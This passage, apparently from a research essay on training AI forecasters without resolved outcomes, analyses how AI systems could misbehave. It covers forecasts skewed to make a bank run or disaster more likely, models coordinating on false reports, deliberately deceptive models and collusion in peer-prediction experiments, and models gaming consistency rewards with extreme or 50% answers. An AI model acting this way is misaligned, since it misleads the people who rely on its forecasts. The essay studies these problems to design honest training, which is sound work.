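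Gemini 3 Pro was also the best forecaster on these questions, with a Brier score of 0.134 compared with 0.149 for OpenAI's GPT-5. A forecaster that shares the resolver's biases might predict its mistakes. If 2% of the answers were wrong, a model that confidently predicted those errors would have a Brier score 0.02 better than one that confidently predicted the truth (author's calculation), which is more than the 0.015 gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. The results don't show that this happened, and Gemini 3 Pro may simply have been the better forecaster, but using a different resolver would remove the doubt.

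The safest arrangement is a fixed set of questions written by people or systems that gain nothing from the forecaster's score and resolved independently. Even with AI assistance, people took an average of 13 minutes to resolve each question carefully, so checking all 1,499 would take about 325 hours. Checking only the 131 disagreements would take about 28 hours (author's calculations), but would miss every mistake on which the resolvers agreed. A fixed set also goes out of date, and its authors may leave out the risks that users care about.

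### Forecasts that change the event

The most serious gap occurs when people act on a forecast before the question resolves. A public warning can cause a panic or prompt someone to prevent a disaster. Researchers call such forecasts performative. The usual guarantee that honesty scores best assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

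Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI publishes a probability *p*, the actual probability of a run becomes

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

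Three forecasts are self-fulfilling: 10%, 60% and 90%. If the AI says 10%, for example, readers stay calm enough for the chance of a run to be 10%. Oesterheld and colleagues call these forecasts fixed points and treat them as the honest answers, because each matches what the AI would believe after publishing it. The Brier score favours none of them.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected Brier score |
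|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

(Author's calculations from their formula.)

The AI gets the best score by announcing that a run is certain, which makes one very likely. The logarithmic score would stop it from claiming certainty, but the highest-scoring forecast would still be about 97%, which would lead to a 94% chance of a run (author's calculation).

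The earlier formula for the expected Brier score shows what goes wrong. With *f*(*p*) as the true probability, it becomes

(*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)).

The second term, the event's uncertainty, is no longer fixed. A forecaster with influence can reduce it by making the event more predictable. A small departure from an honest forecast adds almost nothing to the first term, the penalty for inaccuracy, because that term squares the error. The second term changes in direct proportion to the departure, so some dishonesty nearly always improves the forecaster's score.

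Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score has this problem. For each score, there are situations where only one forecast is honest but a different one scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best-scoring forecast between 0% and 100% is almost never honest. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that proper scores can reward manipulating the world, even in a model that includes audits.

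For rare events, this matters even when the forecast has very little influence on the outcome. Suppose that raising the published forecast by ten percentage points makes the event one point more likely. If the honest forecast is 10%, the best report under the Brier score is 5%. If the honest forecast is below 5.6%, the best report is zero. With a tenth as much influence, the best report is still zero when the honest forecast is below about 0.5%.

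Warnings that prevent disasters have the opposite effect. Suppose a pandemic has a 20% chance if the published forecast is zero, and each percentage point added to the forecast prompts precautions that lower the chance by 0.2 points. The honest forecast is 16.7%, but the best-scoring one is 21.4%, because exaggerating the danger makes a pandemic less likely and easier to predict (author's calculations). The exaggeration might be welcome here, but readers would no longer get the AI's actual estimate.

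All of this evidence comes from proofs and from simulations of simple artificial worlds. Backtesting also removes the direct incentive, because no forecast can change an event that has already happened. The incentive appears when a trainer rewards a model for forecasts that people read before the outcome. It would be stronger for an AI agent that can also send messages or trade.

Oesterheld and colleagues examine several remedies. For yes-or-no questions, a score can be designed so that the highest-scoring forecast is as close as desired to the actual probability, if the trainer knows a limit on how much the forecast can influence the outcome. But such a score must reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it might forecast badly where accuracy earns little reward. They also prove that when there are three or more possible outcomes, no proper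 score can make the gap between the highest-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities arbitrarily small.

Another remedy is to train the model to match past outcomes without rewarding it for changing future ones. Repeating this process can lead to an honest forecast, but not necessarily a good one. In the bank example, suppose the newspaper replaces each forecast with the frequency of runs that the last one produced. A forecast that starts between 10% and 60% falls towards 10%, while one that starts just above 60% rises towards 90% (author's calculation). Near 90%, the AI would be honest and well calibrated, but its forecasts would keep causing bank runs.

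The most direct defence is to withhold some forecasts from anyone who could act on them, and train only on those. A trainer could keep a random tenth of the bank forecasts secret and score the model on whether those banks suffered runs. The published forecasts would then earn no reward, so the model would gain nothing by causing a run. This is harder for rare events, because the trainer would need ten times as many questions to observe the same number of events. The banks' managers would also receive no warning in the withheld cases. And the model would learn to predict how likely a run is when nobody has read the forecast, rather than how likely it is once the forecast is published.

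## Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Ukraine's NATO membership in 2045 has no outcome to train on yet, but other forecasters can estimate its probability today. A trainer could take one of their probabilities, *r*, and put it where the outcome would normally go. The logarithmic score then becomes

*r* ln *q* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *q*),

which is highest when the model's forecast *q* equals *r*. The Brier version is the squared distance (*q* − *r*)². Whoever supplies *r*, whether a person, a market or another model, is the reference forecaster.

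An accurate reference forecast provides more training signal per question than an outcome does. If the reference forecast for the ceasefire question is 10%, and that is the correct probability, then among the four rollouts at 5%, 10%, 20% and 45%, the 10% rollout gets the highest Brier advantage on that single question. Outcomes favour it only on average over many comparable questions (author's calculations). Dividing by the spread of rewards does not change which rollout does best, because scoring against the reference gives only one possible set of rewards, and so only one spread.

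This kind of scoring also suits forecasts of catastrophes. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that someone who can collect a payment only if a firm survives does best by reporting no risk of bankruptcy. A score based on a reference forecast can be calculated before anything happens. But this scoring also trains the model to predict the reference forecaster, including its mistakes.

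### Market prices as the reference

Levy trained three small Qwen models on the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume, using the current market price as *r*. Each prompt included a news summary written by another model. The reward was the logarithmic score above, with a floor of −5. The models saw each question once, and their forecasts on the last 128 served as the test.

| Model | Score before training | Score after training |
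|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.661 | −0.415 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | −0.975 | −0.305 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | −0.995 | −0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without this training | −0.62 | |
| Answering 50% every time (author's calculation) | −0.693 | |

The small models overtook a much larger one at matching prices, but Levy did not compare their forecasts with outcomes. All three started out worse than a constant forecast of 50%, so part of the gain may come from giving up extreme forecasts.

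Levy concludes that training on true probabilities is orders of magnitude faster than training on outcomes, and that prices are a good substitute for true probabilities. The comparison is unfair to training on outcomes, because Levy's outcome runs included the division by the spread of rewards, which distorts training. Turtel and colleagues also trained successfully on outcomes alone.

Scoring forecasts against prices instead of outcomes reduces noise but can add bias. A single outcome is a very noisy label, but these errors cancel out over many questions, whereas more questions won't correct the error in prices if traders overestimate some kind of event. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend prices where the training data contain few similar questions and outcomes where they contain many. For example, if traders price 10% events at 12%, the price is the better guide until the trainer has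 about 225 comparable outcomes. If they price 1% events at 2%, outcomes become the better guide after about 100 (author's calculations).

Prices are probably least reliable for rare, distant events. Suppose an event has a 0.1% chance of happening within ten years, but a share that pays $1 if it happens costs 3 cents. A trader who bets against it pays 97 cents to receive $1 a decade later, a return of about 0.3% a year (author's calculation). Unless the platform pays interest, few people would tie up their money to correct the price. Lee and colleagues add that prices may be noisier in markets with few participants.

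A model trained only on prices will also struggle to beat the market, so Lee and colleagues suggest combining prices with outcomes. They describe a scheme by Halawi and colleagues that accepts any forecast up to 15 percentage points from the price in the direction of the outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, any forecast from 60% to 75% counts as correct. This rule works poorly for rare events. If the price was 1% and the event didn't happen, it accepts any forecast from 0% to 1%, so a forecaster who always gives disasters a 0% chance is nearly always counted as correct.

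They also suggest scoring forecasts against a later market price. Suppose a ceasefire has a 10% chance, and talks in February have a 20% chance of going well. If they go well, the chance of a ceasefire rises to 42%; otherwise it falls to 2%. The February price would average 10%, the same as the final outcome, and have only 28% of the outcome's variance (author's calculations). If there is no market, the model's own later forecast could be used instead, but it would keep any error that new evidence hadn't corrected.

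### Forecasters who predict each other

Markets don't cover most questions about the distant future. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose recruiting people with strong forecasting records and splitting them into two teams that can't communicate with each other. Everyone forecasts the same question, and each person's reward depends on the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median.

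Forecasters who are scored against each other can all settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In this simplified version, all three win a large prize if their answers match and nothing otherwise. Any shared answer is then an equilibrium, whether it is 0, 100 million or 500 million, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their answer alone.

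To rule out the first two equilibria, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always makes a real effort, that the others know at least one person in the group does, and that everyone expects careful research to lead to the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the research, which leaves 500 million as the only equilibrium.

These assumptions don't guarantee that 500 million is correct, because the argument holds equally well if careful research leads everyone to the same wrong number. A trainer who wanted to use the method on language models would also need a counterpart to Anna, such as a human panel or a model whose own reward doesn't depend on agreement.

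Karger and colleagues tested the incentive on 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021. Participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. For each, they gave a best guess and four other percentiles. The researchers told one group that its forecasts would be scored against the outcomes, another that its forecasts would be scored against those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third that its forecasts would not be scored. The table shows median errors on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

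| Group | People | Error of best guess | Error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not scored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The two scored groups made about equally accurate best guesses (p = 0.40), and both beat the group without scoring. When all five percentiles were counted, the group scored against outcomes did slightly better (p = 0.03). This second result is weak evidence about forecasts of extreme risks, because the measure takes the squared distance from each percentile to the outcome, so someone could improve their expected score by giving the same number for the 5th and the 95th percentile.

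The participants in this experiment were predicting known experts, whom the researchers scored against outcomes. Lehmann notes that the experiment therefore did not test two teams predicting each other. The participants may have assumed that the experts would be close to the truth, so the result supports using a trusted reference forecaster more than it supports having equals predict each other. Lehmann also reports a 2025 study by Atanasov and colleagues on low-probability events, in which scoring people against the combined reports of others improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did.

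The second study did use two teams. In August 2020, about two dozen experienced forecasters spent two weeks estimating US deaths from COVID-19, first under existing policies and then under each of 13 alternatives, such as a federal mask mandate. The questions about alternative policies have no outcome. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They estimated that the most effective policy, a package of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, would save over 40,000 lives that year.

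The forecasts under existing policies could be checked against outcomes, and the forecasts were far too low. The pooled median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the US reported almost 379,000. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, and the US had almost three times that many deaths by the end of September. Agreement between careful, separate teams did not prevent a large error in the totals. The ranking of policies may still have been sound, and later research supported parts of it. However, several studies found little evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had rated the best single policy.

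In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. The average difference was about 15%.

### How agreement can silence a warning

Rewarding agreement discourages people from using what only they know. Lehmann gives the example of a game in which two players label the same picture and win if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

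Scoring a forecast against another forecast can hide a warning of a rare event. Suppose a coup has a 1% chance, and each forecaster privately looks for a warning sign that appears 80% of the time before a coup and 10% of the time otherwise. A forecaster who sees the sign should put the chance of a coup at 7.5%. The reference forecaster looks independently and will probably not see it, in which case they will report 0.2%. The first forecaster therefore scores best by reporting 1.3%, the average of what the reference forecaster might report, weighted by how likely each report is.

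The problem shrinks when the reference forecaster knows more:

| Independent signs the reference forecaster has checked | Best report for someone who believes 7.5% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 5.8% |
| 10 | 7.2% |

(Author's calculations, invented probabilities.)

With ten signs, the reference forecaster can usually tell whether a coup is coming, so predicting their report is almost the same as predicting the event. For a similar reason, Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the team has a 0.5% chance of missing it.

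### Letting the last forecaster settle the question

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, design a market around a well-informed reference forecaster. It works in four steps:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds some private information and reports a probability once.
2. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
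3. The last forecast, *r*, takes the place of the outcome. A forecaster who moved the market from *q*₀ to *q* receives *r* ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀)).
4. The final few forecasters receive a flat fee instead.

Someone who raises the forecast from 3% to 10% gains 0.18 if the market closes at 20% and loses 0.05 if it closes at 2% (author's calculations).

The flat fee removes an incentive to mislead. Under this kind of scoring, two forecasters who agree on 99% earn more than two who agree on 50%, so an earlier forecaster gains by pushing the last one towards certainty. This is hard if many others report in between, because their information outweighs the false report. Forecasters near the end could do it more easily, so they get the flat fee instead. If the organiser wants 20 scored forecasters on average and pays the last five a flat fee, the market should have a 4% chance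 of closing after each report.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that each forecaster does best by reporting honestly if everyone else does. If everyone instead repeats the same number regardless of what they know, nobody improves the forecast and they all earn nothing. In another equilibrium, everyone swaps the meanings of Yes and No, though Srinivasan and colleagues consider this less plausible.

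The proof needs two strong assumptions. The first is a common prior, meaning that all forecasters hold the same beliefs about the event and how evidence relates to it before they see any private information. The second is that their private information is independent once the outcome is fixed. In the coup example, if a coup is coming, the fact that one forecaster sees the warning sign must not make another more likely to see it. Two forecasters who read the same mistaken news report violate this assumption.

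The design also requires every forecaster to bring a minimum amount of information. Srinivasan and colleagues warn in a footnote that when the distribution of outcomes has extreme tails, the tail probabilities may be hard to obtain. They did not test the market on people or models, and they call such tests the most important next step. An organiser with access to trusted forecasters could place them at the end, where they would again fill Anna's role.

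### Truth serums

Economists have proposed many other ways to reward honest answers that nobody can check. In peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues introduced in 2005, the organiser uses one person's answer to predict another's. If a reviewer likes a paper, for example, the organiser calculates how likely a second reviewer is to like it too, and scores that probability against the second reviewer's verdict. To do this, the organiser has to know the reviewers' prior beliefs and how they interpret evidence.

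The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, avoids this by asking people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. An answer scores higher if it is more common than people predicted. The method works only for answers that fall into categories, and the original version needs a large group.

Both methods have dishonest equilibria, in which forecasters can score at least as well as they would by being honest. According to Lehmann, players of a simple, repeated peer-prediction game in a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, while players who received a flat fee were more honest. The game made such coordination unusually easy because it had only two possible answers and displayed the potential earnings. But reinforcement learning also repeats a task many times and reinforces whatever earns reward,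 so a model could plausibly learn to coordinate on false reports too.

Most of the positive evidence for truth serums does not carry over to training. Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 such methods, found that experimenters usually told participants that honesty would maximise their reward, without explaining the scoring. This often worked. In one study, people who had not received this assurance said they would donate 77% of their earnings on average, while those who had received it said 47%. When the donation was real, people gave 44%. A model in training responds to the rewards it receives, so an assurance would not make up for a reward that favours something other than honesty.

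### Peer prediction between language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt peer prediction to language models. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer, *A*ₜ, is before and after reading another model's answer, *A*ₛ. The second model earns

ln P(*A*ₜ given *A*ₛ) − ln P(*A*ₜ).

If reading the second answer raises the expert's probability for the first from 1% to 4%, the score is ln 4, or 1.39. If it lowers the probability to 0.5%, the score is −0.69. Every model takes both roles in turn. The idea is that a correct answer can help the expert predict even other models' mistakes, while a false answer helps less.

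In the main training experiment, the researchers first made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model less accurate by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then collected answers from four copies of Llama, one of which they had told to deceive, on about 37,000 questions in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and law. Although the expert had only 135 million parameters, training the less accurate model to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones recovered most of its lost accuracy. This worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

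Qiu and colleagues also make the more surprising claim that weak experts resist deception by strong models. Models acting as ordinary judges did worse than chance at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap exceeded a hundredfold. They compare a weak expert to a juror who can't work out the answer alone. That juror has to rely on the witness, so a lying witness does more damage to the juror's predictions and gets a much lower score.

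The advantage can reverse as the expert improves. The researchers measured how well the scores of individual answers correlated with whether the answers were right:

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, right answers tended to score worse than wrong ones. A trainer therefore has to choose the expert by testing it on questions with known answers.

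All of the questions had known answers, and none were forecasts. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The results in mathematics may not carry over to forecasts of a war, which have no equivalent of a worked solution that a weak expert could follow.

### When the forecasters are copies

Every method that relies on agreement assumes that forecasters' errors are at least partly independent. Copies of one language model share their training data and often their search results. The earlier 0.5% chance that a 50-person team misses an article depends on 50 independent searches. If 50 copies run the same search, the chance that they all miss the article is 90%. Similarly, ten copies that look for the same warning sign provide only one piece of evidence, which would bring the best report in the coup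 example back to 1.3%.

Adding more copies barely helps. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.8, averaging 50 copies' forecasts reduces the typical error by about 10%, compared with 86% for 50 independent forecasters (author's calculations).

Trained forecasters shared a mistake in Levy's experiment. One question was whether the ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break down by July 11, 2025. The news summary wrongly implied that it had, and the model answered 100% when the market price was 0.6%. Levy found that errors in the summaries consistently misled models of every size, even at the end of training. Scoring against the market price penalized this mistake. If the models had been scored against one another's forecasts instead, they would have earned a high reward for agreeing.

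Models can also agree without any evidence. Suppose a trainer rewards each of the four ceasefire rollouts for being close to the average of the other three. The 20% rollout gets a perfect score, because the others, at 5%, 10% and 45%, average 20%. Further training would make the forecasts more alike, whatever the true probability was. If all rollouts answered 0% to every question about disasters, they would all get perfect scores (author's calculations).

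Qiu and colleagues varied how many of four models deceived. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored better when one model deceived, but deceptive answers scored better when two or three did. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored better when two did, and the results with three were mixed. The paper's theorems cover one model deceiving alone, and Qiu and colleagues describe collusion as an open problem.

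The paper addresses the worry about similarity with an experiment on three model families, Mistral, Llama and Gemma, each in an honest and a deceptive version. Small experts again did better against larger models, even though half of the six participants were deceptive. In another test, the method also detected a model that had never been instructed to mislead people but had learned to do so from ordinary training on human feedback.

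This is reasonable evidence that the method does more than reward similar answers. But the experiments tested deception, which is a different problem from honest mistakes that several models share. An expert that holds a popular misconception can better predict the answers of others who hold it, so the scoring formula would reward the misconception. Using models from different families helps only where their errors differ, and models from different companies are trained on much of the same internet text.

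Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, who recommend reciprocal scoring for risks such as engineered pandemics, advise treating such scores "warily, as imperfect proxies". They would trust them only if they reduce noise or bias, or help predict things that researchers can measure. A trainer could follow this advice by checking whether models that do well on agreement also do well on questions that resolve. The check would reveal a general weakness, but not a false belief that matters only decades from now. (Checking whether one model's forecasts are logically consistent, or grading its reasoning, raises separate questions.)

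### Auditing a random sample

Some questions can be answered only with a lot of work, such as whether a scientific result would replicate or whether a cyberattack caused serious damage. A trainer can investigate a random sample of these questions and score only the forecasts about them. Lehmann explains that this keeps forecasters honest if each forecast has the same chance of being investigated. The expected reward is then the ordinary proper score multiplied by that chance, so the best report doesn't change. Researchers could obtain honest forecasts about ten studies even if they planned to replicate only one, chosen at random.

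Auditors have to choose questions at random. If they are ten times as likely to investigate when something seems to have gone wrong, the best-scoring forecast for an event with a 1% chance rises to 9.2%, as it did when the trainer gave extra weight to disasters. The model must also be unable to tell which questions will be audited, or it could learn to forecast carefully only on those.

Audits can also correct a reference forecaster. The trainer scores every forecast against the reference, and on a random 2% of questions adds 50 times the difference between the outcome score and the reference score. The average reward then equals what it would be if every outcome were known (author's derivation). But the corrections are so large that they bring back much of the noise the reference forecaster was supposed to remove.

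When events are rare, an audit must cover many questions to include more than a few events. If investigating each question takes 40 hours, auditing 2% of 10,000 questions takes 8,000 hours instead of 400,000. But if each event has a 1% chance of happening, the 200 audited questions would contain two events on average, and none 13% of the time (author's calculations).

No investigation can establish today whether Ukraine will be in NATO in 2045. An auditor can only check a forecast on such a question against another forecast from a better-informed judge, such as a panel of specialists who spend weeks on each question. The panel's forecast could be a much better reference than one from another copy of the model, because the panel can interview officials or commission new research. But if the specialists share the model's blind spots, as the COVID-19 forecasters may have shared one another's,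 they will confirm its mistakes.

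## Checking forecasts for consistency

A trainer can detect that a model's forecasts contradict each other before any outcome is known. If a model gives Ukraine a 40% chance of being in NATO in 2045 and a 70% chance of being outside it, the two probabilities add up to 110%, so at least one of them is wrong.

### Rules for related forecasts

| Check | Rule | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|---|
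| Negation | An event and its negation add up to 100% | Ceasefire 60%, no ceasefire 50% |
| Consequence | If one event implies another, it can't be the likelier of the two | Nuclear war by 2030 5%, by 2040 3% |
| Conjunction | Two events together can't be likelier than either alone | Ceasefire 10%, ceasefire and new elections 15% |
| Conditional | The chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, is the chance of both | Ceasefire 10%, elections if there is a ceasefire 50%, both 8% |
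| Expected evidence | A forecast is a weighted average of the forecasts for each way another event could go | Recession 40%, but 10% if the government falls and 30% if it survives |

A war that starts by 2030 has also started by 2040, so an event can't be less likely to happen by a later deadline than by an earlier one. This version of the consequence check suits distant risks because it links forecasts that will resolve soon with forecasts that won't.

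### The arbitrage measure

Researchers compare different kinds of contradiction by treating forecasts as prices. Suppose a model gives 60% to a ceasefire and 50% to no ceasefire. A trader sells the model one ticket for $0.60 that pays $1 if there is a ceasefire, and another for $0.50 that pays $1 if there isn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the trader collects $1.10, pays $1 and keeps $0.10 whatever happens. If the two forecasts added up to 90%, the trader would buy both tickets instead.

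Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a trader can guarantee a profit exactly when no probability distribution fits all the forecasts. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes measuring inconsistency by the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. A standard optimisation program can calculate this from the forecasts alone. In the ceasefire example, the trader stakes $1 on each of two tickets and is guaranteed a profit of $0.10, so the inconsistency is $0.05 per dollar.

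Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, the study on which much of the later research builds, use a version in which prices move as the trader trades. If a model gives an event probability *a* and its negation probability *b*, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

Forecasts of 60% for an event and 50% for its negation give a profit of 0.01, and the researchers count anything from 0.01 upwards as a violation. The measure is stricter when a forecast is near 0% or 100%. Forecasts of 1% and 89% also miss 100% by ten points, but they give 0.057. A large contradiction about a rare event can still pass. If a model gives nuclear war 0.1% and its negation 99%, its two implied probabilities of war, 0.1% and 1%, differ tenfold, but the profit is only 0.005 (author's calculations).

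### Consistency and accuracy

Paleka and colleagues used 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. All resolved between May and August 2024, after the tested models' training data ended. Another model combined the questions into related sets, and each forecaster answered every question separately. The forecasters were versions of eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

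The table shows how strongly each check's average violation correlated with the forecasters' Brier scores. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chain of two conditionals | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase (same question, new wording) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
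| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| "A or B" equals A plus "B without A" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| A plus B equals "both" plus "either" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Limits on "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional checks did best on both sets. Negation, the simplest check, pointed the wrong way on the news questions.

The overall correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because better models tend to do better at everything. Error rates on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. A second measure of inconsistency, which compares each contradiction with the random error of a forecaster that samples possible futures, correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66. But the study covered few forecasters, and it left out any that did worse than answering 50% every time.

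To test longer horizons, the researchers generated 900 questions that resolve by 2028 and built 3,000 checks from them. One set of questions covers whether the US will pass a law on the ethical use of AI in energy management, whether Canada will adopt a national AI policy, and whether both will happen. Anyone can measure a model's consistency on these questions now, but we won't know until 2028 whether the more consistent models were also more accurate.

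### Newer models and longer horizons

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. One set of answers gave 40% and 38.3% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.7%, rather than 78.3%, to the two combined. The profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting such inconsistencies varied about a hundredfold between models, while their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Ranking the models by guaranteed profit gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a correlation of 0.91, although some models may have seen the outcomes during training.

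They also asked about the return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead. The guaranteed profit was between 0.7 and 0.8 cents per dollar staked at all three horizons, compared with 0.2 cents for the next day's return.

How often the model contradicted itself depended heavily on how the researchers asked the questions. When OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B saw all 14 questions about a stock in one prompt, its contradictions almost disappeared. They increased when the prompt mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70%. A trainer should therefore put related questions in separate prompts. Otherwise the model could learn to give consistent forecasts within one answer but still contradict itself when different users each ask one question.

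*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models by obtaining the same probability in two ways. In one task, a model read the track records of several news sources and estimated how likely a claim was to be true. In separate prompts, it estimated how likely one source was to be careful, how likely the claim was if that source was careful, and how likely it was if the source was careless. Potash combined these answers into a second estimate for the claim. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two estimates differed by less than two percentage points on average.

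Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). This could help users more than a comparison between models, because it shows which of a model's answers to distrust. Part of the relationship is arithmetic, since two different answers can't both be right. The gap also doesn't show which answer to correct. Where it was large, the direct answer was on average the less accurate of the two for Gemini 3.8 Flash and the more accurate for Claude Haiku 5.5. Potash kept the main probabilities between 10% and 90%, so the test provides no evidence about rare events.

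Chandak and colleagues found that training on short-range questions can make long-range forecasts more consistent. They ran the 2028 checks on OpenForecaster before and after its training, which did not reward consistency.

| Check | Average violation before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| Conditional | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% |
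| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| All ten | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

The paper's main text reports an overall improvement of 44%, which is larger than the improvement in its detailed results. On the second measure, the main text reports a 19% improvement, but the detailed results show 4%.

The smaller figures still show some benefit from training without any long-range outcomes. But consistency improved only modestly on the conditional check, which had tracked accuracy best in 2024, and got worse on the negation check. The average negation violation rose from about the equivalent of giving 50% to an event and 70% to its negation to the equivalent of giving them 50% and 74% (author's calculations). This may be because the model learned to lean towards the same answer however the question was worded, but the researchers did not test this.

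### Rewarding consistency

Consistency can be checked without knowing outcomes, so it is a tempting reward for forecasts of distant and rare events. Lee and colleagues propose giving forecasters an additional reward for consistent reasoning, and Andrews and Sarkar suggest scoring whole sets of answers by the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from their inconsistencies.

This reward is easy to maximize when used alone. A model that forecasts 0% for every disaster and 100% for every negation passes all ten checks. A more careful model that gives a disaster 1% and its negation 98% does slightly worse, with a violation of 0.002 (author's calculation). Andrews and Sarkar make the same point with a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

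The problem also affects less extreme forecasts. A model can assign any probabilities to two unrelated disasters and still give consistent forecasts for "both", "either" and "neither", for example by treating the disasters as independent. Consistency checks can't determine whether the right probability of nuclear war is 0.1% or 10%.

The correlation between consistency and accuracy was found in models that had not been trained to pass the checks. A model that passed them probably did so by reasoning well, which also helps with forecasting. Once consistency is rewarded, training favours whatever produces it most easily. For instance, a model that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks and fails both conditional ones (author's calculation). Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to exploit the measure in this way.

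One of their experiments supports the warning. A program wrote related questions for each forecast, collected GPT-4o mini's answers, and adjusted them to the consistent set that would earn a trader the largest guaranteed profit. This made the forecasts more consistent on the targeted checks, but not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

This seems to conflict with a theorem, extended in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), that replacing inconsistent forecasts with the nearest consistent ones improves their total Brier score whatever happens. In the ceasefire example, 60% and 50% become 55% and 45%, which improves the total by 0.005 with or without a ceasefire. But the theorem guarantees an improvement only in the total. If the ceasefire happens, moving its forecast from 60% to 55% made that forecast worse. The gain is also tiny for rare events, since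 correcting forecasts of 0.1% for a nuclear war and 99% for its negation improves the total by only 0.00004 (author's calculations).

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers more optimistic evidence, though from mathematics. A very small model could tell honest GPT-5 solutions from deceptive ones by how well the solutions to related problems predicted each other. When the same model judged the solutions directly, the deceptive ones misled it. Related mathematical problems share facts that a false solution may contradict, but forecasts of unrelated disasters have fewer such links.

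### When training for consistency collapses

Dragonevskiy tested consistency as a training objective on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that judged simple statements, such as which of two mountains is higher. Training rewarded correct answers on known facts and penalized the model for the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against it. The trader could exploit contradictions between the model's judgments of a statement and its negation, or of the Russian and English versions of a question.

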